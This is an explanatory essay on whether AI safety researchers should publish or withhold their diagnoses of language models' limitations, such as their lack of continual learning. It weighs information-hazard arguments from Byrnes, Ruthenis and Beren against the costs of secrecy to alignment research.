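# When withholding a diagnosis of language-model limitations reduces AI risk

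## What it means to withhold a diagnosis, and what the argument must show

Some AI safety researchers believe that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. They also believe that AGI could go catastrophically wrong once somebody does build it. A researcher with both beliefs may think she has worked out why language models fall short. If she publishes her explanation, other safety researchers can check it and plan around it, but companies trying to build AGI can also read it and, if she is right, learn what to fix. She could instead say nothing, or say only that she expects language models to stall. Which choice is safest depends on several facts that she may be badly placed to judge.

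### Language models, scaling and the wish for more time

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train it on text, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training turns this predictor into an assistant, or rewards it for solving problems correctly, a method called reinforcement learning. The developers then freeze the weights and release the model. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* explains that nothing the model receives after that point becomes part of it, including the documents users give it and the preferences they ask it to remember. This material sits in the context window, the text the model can take into account while producing an answer.

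Scaling means making the model larger, training it on more data and using more computing power, while keeping the basic method the same. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) says developers are now scaling up reinforcement learning on top of language models, so the question is broader than whether a bigger text predictor becomes AGI. For the researcher's choice, scaling succeeds if language models reach AGI by extending known methods, including reinforcement learning, and stalls if they need a new idea. Her explanation helps a builder of AGI only if scaling stalls, because otherwise the builder gets there without it.

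The case for delaying AGI is that it gives alignment researchers more time to learn how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, a problem many of them think is far from solved. Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, wrote that creating a general intelligence with powers of reasoning beyond the human would bring "a serious, indeed existential, risk", meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. Steven Byrnes, in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, adds that some of the work cannot be hurried, because conceptual research may take years however many people a laboratory hires at the last moment. The argument for withholding a diagnosis depends on the assumption that delay helps, which not everyone in the field accepts.

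### Four grades of disclosure

A diagnosis is a conclusion about what language models cannot do, and it may include a mechanism that explains why. The observed failure is evidence for the diagnosis, and a remedy is something that someone might build on it. An author can publish any of these four parts without the others. Language models' lack of memory between conversations is a convenient example, because people have published each of the four parts about it.

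The *conclusion* is the bare claim that language models lack some ability or, with even less detail, that they will not reach AGI. Patel (2025) put his in a subtitle of *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*: "Continual learning is a huge ...". Continual learning means lasting learning from experience after deployment, as a new employee does in her first six months. A reader of the subtitle learns roughly what is missing but not why.

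An *observed failure* is a test result that other people can repeat. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Scores run from 0 to 100 per cent, with ten points for each of ten cognitive domains. One domain is long-term memory storage, which includes retaining the gist of a story and applying a user's correction consistently over time. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent, but both scored zero in memory storage. These scores locate and measure the weakness but don't establish its cause.

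The *mechanism* is the explanation of what in the architecture or training produces the failure. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) offers one for memory. Most language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention layers relate the pieces of text in the context window to one another, and do so afresh with every new piece. Feedforward layers hold what the model absorbed in training. Information in the context window never alters the feedforward layers, so the model loses that information once it drops out of the window. The paper describes attention as updating at infinite frequency and the feedforward layers as updating at zero frequency. It compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

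That is only half an explanation, because it leaves open why developers do not keep training the model as it works. The usual answer is catastrophic forgetting, which Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, describe as new learning that reduces proficiency on old tasks. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) notes the same loss when developers adapt a finished model to a new subject or to longer texts. The complete explanation of the memory failure is therefore that the context does not reach the long-term weights, and that adding it to them by ordinary training damages what is already there.

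A *remedy* is a proposal for removing the limitation. Behrouz and colleagues fill the gap between the two extremes with a "continuum memory system", a set of blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks adapt and forget quickly, while slow blocks retain information for longer. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) then addresses how to move knowledge from the context into the long-term parameters. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model periodically stops taking input, writes recent material into new parameters to avoid overwriting the old ones, and then rehearses on data it has generated itself.

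Knowing one grade is not enough to infer the next. People can propose different mechanisms for the same failure. Mark Girolami, a Cambridge professor and co-founder of the start-up Devotion AI Labs, told Tech.eu in *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) that he sees the inability to learn from an organisation's experience mainly as a matter of how people design and deploy AI systems, and not necessarily as a fundamental limit of the architecture. His company therefore leaves the language model as it is and builds a second model that learns how a firm works and rewrites the prompts. One mechanism can also suggest several remedies. Mint describes work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model writes its own training notes and updates its weights from them. A simpler remedy is to mix old training data in with the new. In the experiments of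 *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, using old data for a quarter of the training text cut forgetting by about 70 per cent.

So the researcher has four decisions to make, one for each grade of diagnosis. Each further grade leaves a builder with less to work out, but it also gives the researcher one more thing to get wrong. For example, she may be right that memory is the obstacle but wrong about what causes the problem and how to fix it.

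### Information hazards and exfohazards

People who favour silence often call a diagnosis an "infohazard", but the term is broad. Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He meant it to include the genome of a lethal pathogen, but also a film spoiler and the news of a son's death told to his dying mother.

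Three of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to AI. An idea hazard arises when a general idea, even without blueprints, is enough to get a capable developer started, as the idea of a fission bomb might be. A development hazard arises when progress in some field creates capabilities with bad consequences, even if nobody intends harm. An attention hazard arises when somebody draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. In Bostrom's example, an adversary may learn from a public debate about defending against viral attack that viral weapons are worth exploring.

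Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected to using one word for all of this in *Don’t use ‘infohazard’ for collectively destructive info*. He wanted to keep "infohazard" for things that a person would rather not hear, such as the end of the novel she is reading. Knowing a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials does the average person no direct harm, and she could even sell the information, yet society would much prefer that nobody knew it. He settled on *exfohazard* for information that is harmless to its holder but dangerous if it spreads. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, gives insights into AI capabilities as the chief example.

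Exfohazards are a subset of information hazards in Bostrom's sense. A spoiler, for example, is an information hazard but not an exfohazard. A correct diagnosis of language models' limitations would be an exfohazard, if it is dangerous at all, because understanding why the models fail doesn't harm the researcher and might help her career. She can therefore keep thinking about the idea, test it in private and discuss it with a trusted colleague, but she has to decide who else to tell.

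### The five premises

Ruthenis and Byrnes have each made a version of the argument that publishing a correct diagnosis would bring AGI sooner and so raise the risk. Call it the hazard argument. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. The diagnosis is correct.
2. It is new to the people who could use it.
3. Those people would act on it if they read it.
4. Silence would delay its discovery by a meaningful time.
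5. Delay lowers the risk from AGI.

The argument for withholding a diagnosis must show that the diagnosis is correct enough to be useful. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so a false diagnosis is not one. Capabilities researchers, who work to make AI systems more powerful, would get no closer to AGI by following a false diagnosis and might lose a year on it. Someone who wants AGI to come later would have little reason to prevent that. The diagnosis doesn't have to be right in every detail, because a partly wrong explanation can still lead to a remedy that works.

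Suppose instead that she is right, and that the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, already know both her idea and its importance. Then withholding it offers no protection, because publication would tell them nothing new. If they know only the idea, the attention hazard remains, since a lab may have it on a list of forty possible obstacles without knowing that it is the one that matters.

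The third premise, uptake, is that a published diagnosis changes what capabilities researchers work on. Researchers may read a true and novel explanation and disbelieve it, or believe it but have no time to act on it. In either case, publishing it does not change when AGI arrives.

Even if others would act on a published diagnosis, the benefit of withholding it is at most the time by which publication would bring AGI forward. Byrnes expects that someone will publish any such insight sooner or later. A commenter on Ruthenis's post gives a small example: if someone tells him a secret he would have found on his own a week later, that person can fairly ask him to keep it for only a week. The longer the delay, the better the fourth premise holds. If three other groups are about to publish the same explanation, a researcher who withholds it gives up the benefits of open discussion for a delay of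 a few weeks.

Last, suppose that silence would delay AGI by two years. The delay makes people safer only if something useful happens in that time or the later world is better able to cope. If neither premise holds, the same danger comes two years later, and silence could even make it worse. If computing power piles up unused while everyone waits for the missing idea (an "overhang"), the idea might cause a larger and more sudden jump in capabilities when it arrives.

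The argument therefore needs all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a one-in-three chance. A one-in-three chance of reducing an existential risk may still be very valuable, so this doesn't refute the argument. But even someone certain of all five would have to weigh the benefit against the harms of silence, such as colleagues continuing to plan for the wrong kind of AI.

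The premises also have to be judged separately for each grade of disclosure. The second premise fails for the conclusion that chatbots do not learn from their users, because everyone who builds chatbots already knows this. It could still hold for a particular remedy that no one has tried.

### Who faces the dilemma

Whether to withhold a diagnosis is a hard choice only for people who both doubt language models and fear AGI. A researcher who fears AGI and expects scaling to succeed has no explanation of failure to withhold. She may know a training trick that she ought to keep quiet about, but it would be dangerous for a different reason. Someone who doubts language models and is relaxed about AGI has every reason to publish and take the credit. Byrnes names Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins as prominent AI thinkers who remain unpersuaded by the basic arguments about AGI risk after years of exposure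 to them. A person who shares that opinion would not object to a paper because it speeds up AGI. Someone who expects scaling to succeed and sees no great danger in it has neither a diagnosis to withhold nor a reason to withhold one.

Her doubt about language models, if well founded, partly supports the first premise, and her fear of AGI provides the motive for the fifth. The other three premises concern what other people know, what they would do with a new idea, and how quickly they would find it on their own. She can be entirely right about language models and still be wrong about all three. The question also arises even if she is not certain of either belief. A researcher who sees a one-in-three chance that scaling will stall still has to decide whether to withhold her explanation, because if scaling does stall, that explanation could be what the labs are missing.

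## The case for silence

Steven Byrnes expects AGI to need ideas that today's language models lack, and other alignment researchers sometimes ask him what he thinks those ideas are. In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, he says he tells them that all his opinions on the subject are "either wrong or infohazards". Colleagues lose little by not hearing a wrong opinion, and sharing a right one might bring AGI much sooner, leaving less time for safety research. Byrnes still refuses when a colleague objects that she works on safety too and that an answer would help her do it well, though he is willing to grant her point.

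His two options leave out opinions that are correct but already familiar to the labs, though he would have trouble identifying them from outside.

### Secret Knowledge X

A reader objected that nobody can solve an engineering problem without being free to talk about it. Byrnes answered with an imaginary discovery, "Secret Knowledge X", and conceded nearly everything to the objector. In this scenario, X is correct and anyone who hears it could work out a useful alignment idea, Y, but X is also a key ingredient for building AGI. The objector would have Byrnes share X now so that work on Y can begin.

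Byrnes would rather wait, arguing that somebody will publish X sooner or later and the objector can start on Y then. Meanwhile, he says, plenty of alignment work doesn't need X, and he points to a list of seven projects of his own and a collection of 200 in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Someone who doesn't want to set the question aside can plan for each possible answer.

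Byrnes uses invented numbers to show why he thinks waiting is better. In his example, AGI arrives ten years after X becomes public, whenever that is. If he publishes today, the field gets ten years to work on both Y and everything else. If he keeps quiet and somebody else publishes in five years, the field still gets ten years on Y, but fifteen on everything else. Byrnes compares speeding up AGI to making every alignment researcher hibernate for some years before getting back to work.

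This calculation holds only if AGI still arrives ten years after X. If an overhang builds up during the wait, AGI might arrive only six years after X. Silence would then leave four fewer years for work on Y and one more year for everything else.

The other projects also have to be worth doing without X. A commenter who strongly agreed with Byrnes argued that if machine learning had frozen at its 2007 level for fifty years, alignment researchers would eventually have stopped making progress, but thought the field was very far from that point. Someone who believes that language models are the wrong kind of AI has more reason to worry about this limit, because some of those 200 interpretability projects may concern a technology that AGI will not use.

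Perhaps nobody will ever publish X. Byrnes imagines that the AI company DeepMind discovers it and keeps it from competitors. DeepMind's own safety team could then work out Y, and the company could go slowly because nobody else would have X. This scenario is optimistic. Y would depend on the few people one company employs, outsiders could not check their work, and nothing would oblige the company to use its lead to work on safety.

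### Telling a colleague in private

Byrnes could tell the colleague and ask her to keep it to herself. He says he might not want to, because he may not know her well or she may be planning to publish her research, which he calls very reasonable. He also suspects that secrets are "a giant awful mess".

To make private sharing safer, Ruthenis argued in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* that researchers should not pass on an idea that a colleague has confided to them as hazardous, even if they think it is nonsense. Alignment researchers have very different theories of how AI could go wrong, so an insight that one considers crucial can look ridiculous to another. Somebody is presumably close to the truth, but the field can't tell who. If everyone leaks the secrets they find silly, the one that matters will leak too, or people will anticipate the leaks and confide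 only in those who already agree with them.

Ruthenis's rule exempts anything you already knew or later discover for yourself. Without this exemption, a stranger could stop you from ever mentioning birds by telling you that birds are an exfohazard. One commenter thought the rule gave every worried bystander a veto over other people's research. Ruthenis replied that only the person who told you the secret has a say in whether you share it.

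The discussion ended with a tidier rule, which is to keep X to yourself until you would have learned it anyway. In practice, people will struggle to tell when that is. Ruthenis admits that someone can half-consciously let a secret steer her research until she derives it "independently" and feels free to share it.

### Deciding case by case

Byrnes does publish some of his ideas. In a later comment he said that he weighs the pros and cons each time and finds this annoying and stressful: "I never know (and never will know) if I’m making the right decisions". To know, he would have to see what would have happened if he had done the opposite.

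Byrnes considers who is speaking and to whom. If AGI does need a new paradigm, he thinks someone has probably already proposed it and been ignored, so a random person who names the right one does little harm. That might change if the speaker were giving a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, or controlled research funding, or released code that others could use at once. Byrnes also asks whether capabilities researchers are likely to find and publish the idea anyway before AGI arrives. If so, he is inclined to keep it to himself and work on something else until they publish it. He notes that this is also a great strategy if the idea is wrong.

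Byrnes rejects a test that would make these decisions easier. Another researcher had proposed calling an idea hazardous only if there is strong evidence for several things, including that it works on real systems at scale. Byrnes replied with an analogy in which present AI systems are aeroplanes and AGI is a rocket that nobody has invented yet. The first rockets would not fly at all, because they lacked parts such as rocket fuel. Whoever invented the fuel would have made important progress without improving any aeroplane. He thinks the most hazardous AI work is happening in theoretical neuroscience, where obscure researchers build models that don't do anything very impressive.

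The analogy is a fair reply to the test, but Byrnes has little to replace it with. Most ideas that do nothing impressive are bad. If performance can't separate the hazardous ideas from the worthless ones, the author has to, and the author is the person most likely to overrate them.

Some people in the field go further than Byrnes and make silence the default. They argue that alignment requires more sequential work than capabilities research, so it falls behind even when a publication helps both. They accept that alignment will be harder for researchers who don't communicate publicly, but think this is still better than the present habit of posting everything. Byrnes prefers judging case by case to any blanket policy. If a post brings AGI infinitesimally closer but does much more for safety, he thinks its author should weigh both effects.

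He also mentions, without agreeing or disagreeing, that some people may follow a principle like "first, do no harm". Someone who follows it might stay silent even if she expected publication to do more good than harm, because she would not want to have helped build the thing she fears.

### Busy laboratories and small nudges

On 29 September 2025 Ruthenis asked other alignment researchers how much speculation about language models' limits is optimal. He had no doubt that it was useful, since alignment researchers need to know whether the models may become a threat, how soon, and whether to invest in experiments or theory. But capabilities researchers also want to know what is holding the models back, and would welcome the accompanying technical suggestions and literature reviews.

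He first described what he called the extremist position in favour of speculating. On this view, AI companies employ world-class researchers and have internal results well ahead of anything public, so they have already thought of whatever an outsider might suggest. The outsider's theory is also probably wrong, and probably nobody will read it.

Ruthenis thinks the last part of this defence undermines itself, because an author who expects her theory to be wrong or to change nobody's mind has no reason to post it. If the theory is correct and has enough effect to be worth posting, it could also do harm, so she should decide whether to post it as though it will matter.

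This is a good answer to false modesty, but it does not show that posting would do more harm than good. A post might change safety researchers' plans while lab researchers ignore it. Posting a wrong theory can also be worthwhile if someone corrects it.

Ruthenis also doubts that the labs have thought of everything. He argues that a large organisation can fully pursue only a limited number of research directions, and that its staff come to agree on which ones seem promising or prestigious. Experts overlook ideas outside their usual focus, and whole fields drift towards what is popular and publishable. He grants that some organisations recognise these problems and try to fix them.

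Byrnes has answered a similar objection, that someone would already have found a much more powerful kind of AI if one existed. In *Foom and Doom 1* he concedes that it is rather rare for a very profitable technology to have a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, although far fewer people were looking for them than are looking for AGI.

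Ruthenis expects arguments to shift a lab researcher's priorities gradually. The researcher already knows that language models may need long-term memory, but that is one of dozens of concerns, and she is probably working on another. Each good argument she reads would move her slightly towards working on memory. Ruthenis suggests that "agency" and "continual learning" may have won the labs' attention because people on Twitter kept talking about them. He relies on a former employee's remark, in *Reflections on OpenAI*, that the company "pays a lot of attention to twitter".

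Posts about the limitations of language models can add up to a change in the labs' direction only if most of them nudge researchers the same way. Critics disagree about what the models lack, so one post may nudge a researcher towards working on memory and the next may nudge her away from it. A fashionable mistake could even lead her away from the right answer. Ruthenis sees some reason to expect the nudges to favour the truth, though he allows that fashion may bias them. If he is right, the argument for silence is stronger for a community choosing its habits than for an author deciding whether to publish one post. That author may contribute very little to the labs' change of direction, and can fairly weigh that contribution against a real improvement in one colleague's research plan.

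Ruthenis added that somebody in 2027 might give a language model a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of old posts and tell it to look for good capability ideas that people overlooked. Earlier writers did not have to consider this risk. An author could then no longer count on obscurity to protect an idea, because the model would find a famous post no more easily than one that eleven people read in 2025.

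After finding the post, however, the model would face the harder task of recognising the one correct idea among thousands of confident mistakes, unless someone paid to test a great many of the ideas. A model with such good judgement would already be a formidable researcher and might not need the post. The danger is greatest if models become good at judging new ideas but remain poor at having them.

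### Does being right about danger mean being right about capabilities?

Ruthenis gives another reason why alignment researchers might see what the labs have missed. People who oppose faster AI progress think the labs are making a mistake. He infers that these critics are right about something in AI that capabilities researchers collectively get wrong. The two sides must therefore have different models of AI, minds or agents, and the critics believe theirs is more accurate. If it is, some of them should have better intuitions about how minds work, and so some better ideas for building one. He also expects people who fail to understand the danger to make other errors about AGI that slow their work.

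An early step in the argument for silence is weak, because a lab can make a mistake without being wrong about how minds work. Its leaders may think AGI is very dangerous but build it anyway because they expect that a less careful company otherwise would. Or they may accept a risk that their critics would not. These disagreements are about competitors and values, so being right about them doesn't teach anyone how to build AGI.

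A technical disagreement about AI risk may not be about how to build AI. A toxicologist can be right that a solvent is dangerous without knowing how to make a better one. Someone who fears AGI because of a detailed theory of how it would learn and choose its goals is more likely to know something about building better AI, because part of that theory might also help a builder. This is much less likely for someone who merely observes that nobody knows how to control a system cleverer than its makers.

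The inference holds only if people who judge the danger correctly also tend to judge capabilities correctly, even after allowing for what lab researchers learn from experiments that outsiders cannot run. Yann LeCun helped to found modern deep learning, yet Byrnes thinks he is badly wrong about the danger. His case suggests that the tendency isn't strong, though one counterexample can't disprove it.

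Ruthenis's argument also works only if lab researchers tend to miss the same things. If 1,000 of them each had an independent 1 per cent chance of finding the missing idea, ten would find it on average, and the chance that none did would be less than one in 20,000. Even if 100 alignment researchers each had a 5 per cent chance, their better intuitions would add almost nothing. Those intuitions matter only if something about the labs makes everyone there overlook the idea together. Ruthenis's argument therefore depends much more on his claim about groupthink than on his claim that alignment researchers understand minds better.

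Ruthenis himself had pointed out that alignment researchers find one another's theories ridiculous, and that nearly all of them think, "Obviously it’s me, and nearly everyone else is wrong". Most of them must therefore be mistaken about something important. The community can still have good reason for caution, because one correct diagnosis among a hundred could be enough to do the damage. But no researcher can conclude from this that her own diagnosis is the correct one.

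### Whether even the conclusion is safe to state

It seemed clear to Ruthenis that nobody should publish a detailed blueprint for AGI to win an argument. He wanted to know how concrete a post could safely be, and he was not sure that even "I don't think LLMs scale to AGI" was safe. That sentence gives no mechanism or remedy, but he worried that it might be true and that someone might argue for it well enough to persuade capabilities researchers.

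Suppose language models are a dead end and the labs refuse to believe it. They then spend their money and their best people on something that will never become AGI. A persuasive essay could end this without giving them any technical ideas, because the labs have plenty of people who could look for an alternative once they wanted one. The danger therefore depends on how convincing the essay is as well as how much detail it contains. A famous scientist who states only the conclusion might do more harm than an unknown one who explains the whole mechanism badly.

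Byrnes is reluctant to argue about language models' limitations for similar reasons. If someone doesn't care about the risk and wants to build a superhuman AI as fast as possible, he doesn't want to talk them out of working on the wrong thing. He would also feel bad about discouraging someone who is preparing for dangerous language models, because he isn't that confident in his view and very few people do such work. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he stated his position but declined to argue for it, partly because of "infohazard issues".

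Ruthenis had already published his doubts about language models in *A Bear Case*. He hesitated again in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. He explained in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that he still did not think current methods would lead to an AI capable of killing everyone, but he saw two reasons not to say so. The labs might stop believing they were on the right track and start looking for new ideas. And if people went on believing that catastrophe was close, governments might rush through drastic regulations that they might never have another good chance to pass. He nevertheless decided to "err on the side of candor".

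To protect the labs' false confidence, Ruthenis would only have had to withhold an opinion from people who might use it dangerously, but to help the regulations through, he would have had to let the public and its legislators act on a belief he thought was false. He also expects the labs' current methods to produce superhuman hacking, which he thinks could cause a global disaster, though not the end of the world. If his silence kept the labs working on language models for longer, it might delay AGI but bring that disaster closer.

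## The case for open discussion

Ruthenis chose openness after weighing up one particular opinion. Others in the field think openness should be the norm, because a community that keeps its ideas about AI to itself gets worse at making AI safe. Publishing is easy to justify if the labs already know what language models lack, but the main objections to secrecy don't depend on that assumption.

Much of this debate takes place on LessWrong, an online forum. One post there describes the forum, at first without naming it, as a place where people believe that some true ideas are too "Risky" to say aloud because they might advance AI capabilities. No government enforces this rule, but people rebuke one another for saying Risky things, warn researchers off projects that might produce Risky results, and abandon any line of thought that leads to Risky ideas. The writer wouldn't publish a design for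 AGI either, but thinks the community has accepted a major handicap without trying hard enough to remove it.

This complaint is about a whole community's habit of silence, so even if it is right, it is little help to a researcher deciding whether to share one diagnosis. If 300 people all keep quiet about how AI works, they may cripple their field, but one more silent person makes little difference. Her diagnosis could also be a rare one that is worth withholding, even if the general habit does harm.

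### Nobody can correct an idea they haven't seen

In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren (2023) writes that he entered the alignment field fairly convinced that secrecy was necessary, but changed his mind after seeing it in practice. People often told him that an idea of theirs was "super infohazardous". When they later explained it, he recognised an idea that had been in the machine-learning literature for years, with very mixed evidence that it worked.

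These people had rarely done a proper literature search. He grants that this can be rational, because checking whether an idea is new takes a lot of work, which is wasted if you have already decided not to use the idea. But people who never check come to believe that dangerous ideas are easy to think of. Even a thorough search can mislead them, since academics seldom publish failures. An apparent gap in the literature may exist because several PhD students tried the obvious thing and gave up.

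Social rewards make the problem worse. Someone who claims to have a dangerous secret seems clever and responsible, and nobody can show that the idea is bad. Beren compares this to a market in which traders can't bet on a price falling, so the price stays too high.

Beren's evidence comes from personal experience, and he could judge only the ideas that people eventually told him. They may have kept their best ones secret for longer. Byrnes has also pointed out that he works much further from mainstream capabilities research than Beren did, so their experiences differ. Still, the basic point about feedback doesn't depend on how often Beren saw the problem.

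The case for open discussion also applies to a single diagnosis. The hazard argument requires the diagnosis to be correct, and silence removes one of the best ways to check it. A researcher who stays silent might spend three years preparing for the wrong kind of AI because of a mistake that a stranger could have spotted in an afternoon. Byrnes thinks silence is a great strategy if the idea is wrong, but that is true only as far as the labs are concerned.

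She can do some checking alone, and the LessWrong post points out that writing code, running it and telling no one is harmless. But Beren says alignment researchers often have neither the desire nor the ability to test their secret ideas, and colleagues often look down on such tests as capabilities work. A claim that language models will still fail when they are 100 times larger is also hard to test on a private budget.

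Beren proposed a test for hazardous ideas, which Byrnes rejected with his rocket analogy. A researcher should withhold an idea only if there is strong evidence that it advances capabilities by more than the median NeurIPS paper, that it works on real systems at scale, and that the machine-learning community doesn't already know it. The idea must also have no implications for safety. Almost no diagnosis could meet that last condition, because nearly any good explanation of why language models fall short would help safety researchers decide what to prepare for. Under this test, a researcher would therefore publish even a diagnosis that helped the labs far more than it helped safety. Beren does accept that someone who discovers a way to train models 100 times faster should generally keep it quiet.

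### Aligning something you can't discuss

The October 2023 post *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* makes a different objection, arguing that nobody can work out how to align a general intelligence without also learning how to make one. Promising alignment work will therefore tend to have implications for capabilities, and researchers who avoid anything that might help the labs will avoid the work most likely to succeed. The post's examples include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment organisation that announced in 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default".

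Self-censorship also spreads to neighbouring subjects. According to the LessWrong post about Risky ideas, people avoid mentioning a published paper because they think it was a big advance, or avoid giving their opinion on what high-level ingredients AGI needs. Working around these omissions slows conversations down and introduces errors.

In his reply to *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, Byrnes agrees that alignment researchers work better and faster when they share information freely. He adds that publishing only the safe parts may not be enough, because the withheld parts might be essential. He still thinks an idea like Secret Knowledge X can wait until someone else publishes it.

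In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter tried to compare the losses from publishing safety research with the losses from withholding it. More than ten times as many people work directly on improving AI capabilities as on safety. If the two groups are equally able and every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10 per cent. If safety researchers instead stopped publishing, and this halved their productivity, the world would lose half its safety research.

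The halving is an invented figure, but the calculation is a good argument against general silence, because giving up even a large amount of safety research can prevent only a small gain in capabilities. It is a much weaker argument against withholding a single diagnosis, because it assumes that safety researchers' ideas are about as useful to the labs as anyone else's, whereas the hazard argument concerns an idea far more useful than average. Another commenter gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. He credited it with letting OpenAI turn its "weird text predictors" into a very useful product. The first commenter was sceptical of the example.

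### Insiders and newcomers

Beren thinks the secrecy norm relies on a "great man" theory of science, in which one genius solves the alignment problem and everyone else hardly matters. He expects progress to come from many people building on one another's work, including people nobody has heard of yet. Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his early discoveries, and could not have made them if physicists had shared their theories only with professors at a few elite universities. Newcomers also need published work to show, and one commenter on LessWrong asked how people could establish themselves as researchers without it.

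His other example is AlexNet, an influential neural network published in 2012. If only the experts of that year had been allowed to know about later advances, he says, almost everybody who has since contributed would have been shut out and progress would have slowed immeasurably. Such a rule would not give people who want AGI to come later the delay they want, because alignment researchers can impose it only on themselves. The much larger capabilities field would keep recruiting newcomers while the alignment field turned them away.

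Some readers thought Beren had the history wrong. One argued that most scientific work applies a few compact ideas, such as quantum mechanics, and that a small group can produce such an idea. Another said Claude Shannon took everyone by surprise when he set out the mathematics of information at Bell Labs. A third replied that Shannon was probably among the first hundred people to encounter the problem, and that someone else would soon have solved it.

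People disagree about whether AI progress comes from a few ideas or from thousands of small contributions. The answer affects how much is at stake in publishing a diagnosis, but doesn't by itself favour publishing or withholding it. In the first case, one correct diagnosis could help the labs a great deal, but it could also transform alignment research. In the second, publishing it would help the labs little, and withholding it would do little harm to alignment research.

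Secrecy also gives power to whoever holds the secrets. Beren describes organisations in which senior people see more hazardous material, decide what counts as hazardous and gain status from both. A leader can defend a decision by saying the reasons are too dangerous to share, which leaves the staff unable to object. Beren warns that cynical people could use the same excuse to isolate colleagues or threaten whistleblowers. A critic of biosecurity work in the effective altruism movement similarly complains that junior people defer to a few cautious insiders who have no time to explain their reasoning.

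These are good reasons to be wary of secrecy inside institutions. But a researcher who keeps one idea to herself starts to create a hierarchy only if she asks colleagues to change their plans because of something she can't tell them.

### Forecasts without reasons

People who expect AGI in three years and people who expect it in twenty will want different research, different laws and perhaps different careers. If the second group keeps its reasons secret, outsiders can't tell whether it has found a real obstacle or is merely confident. A diagnosis could also affect what a law should cover. If legislators regulate AI systems by the computing power needed to train them, and the researcher expects AGI to come from a method that needs far less, her explanation would be the best reason to write the law differently.

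One defender of private discussion compares AI forecasting to the early days of nuclear weapons, when it was sensible for scientists not to discuss openly whether a bomb was possible, because doing so would have revealed information. Similarly, someone may expect AGI soon because of particular technologies that could be combined. A forecaster can therefore have good reasons to keep her evidence private, but everyone else still has to plan without it.

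*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* adds that governments listen to people with standing in AI research. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who warn about AI risk, earned that standing by publishing work on AI. If people who worry about the risk stop publishing, the next generation of professors will tend to be people who don't worry about it. A commenter disagreed, expecting this effect to take decades and arguing that experts outside the labs are more credible because their salaries don't depend on building AGI. The original argument is also mainly about careers, and withholding one post would do little to the reputation of someone who publishes plenty of other work.

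### Vague harms and vague benefits

In the comments on *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, the writer suggested three reasons why researchers might overrate the danger of speaking. People fear making things worse more than they enjoy making them better. They feel more responsible for what they do than for what they leave undone. Fear also makes them treat uncertain harms as likely and uncertain benefits as doubtful.

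Some people find it plausible that a published paper will make catastrophe more likely by speeding up capabilities research, but doubt that capabilities researchers who worry about AI risk make it less likely by lending the problem credibility. Both effects are indirect and hard to measure. One writer thought most people would do more good if they stopped worrying that their work will advance timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk.

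Byrnes replied that if earlier AGI is bad, a researcher should count even a tiny speed-up as a harm, and then publish if the benefit is larger. Other actions bring AGI much closer for an infinitesimal gain in safety, and someone who has decided in advance to ignore timelines can't tell which kind of action she is considering. He also asked whether the writer believed that earlier AGI does no harm, since that would make most of the post unnecessary. The writer answered that the trade-offs were bad on "pretty much any view" of the benefit of slowing AI down.

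That is too strong, because the post describes the drawbacks of withdrawal at length but doesn't estimate how much time it would gain. Someone who thinks her silence will delay AGI by a year, and that the year would save many lives, could accept all of those drawbacks and still stay silent. The writer also said, without much confidence, that alignment probably won't be that hard, which makes extra time seem less valuable.

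The remark about fear still helps if she applies it to both sides of her calculation. If she counts a one-in-a-thousand chance that a lab reads her post and changes direction, she should also count a one-in-a-thousand chance that an alignment researcher reads it and abandons a hopeless project.

### Sharing with a few trusted people

As a compromise, a researcher who has diagnosed a limitation could tell only people she trusts. The LessWrong post about risky ideas recommends private groups for discussing capabilities, with an email address where outsiders can send suggestions. To keep out cranks, the group could require a working demonstration with each suggestion.

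Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment, published a detailed policy of this kind. It sorts projects into secret, private and public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only defined groups about a private one. Each secret project has a written list of everyone who knows about it, and people already on the list can object to additions. Staff normally share the information by word of mouth, and only with people who need it. They are not allowed to reveal even that the company is interested in an already published technique for training networks faster, because this could draw attention to the technique.

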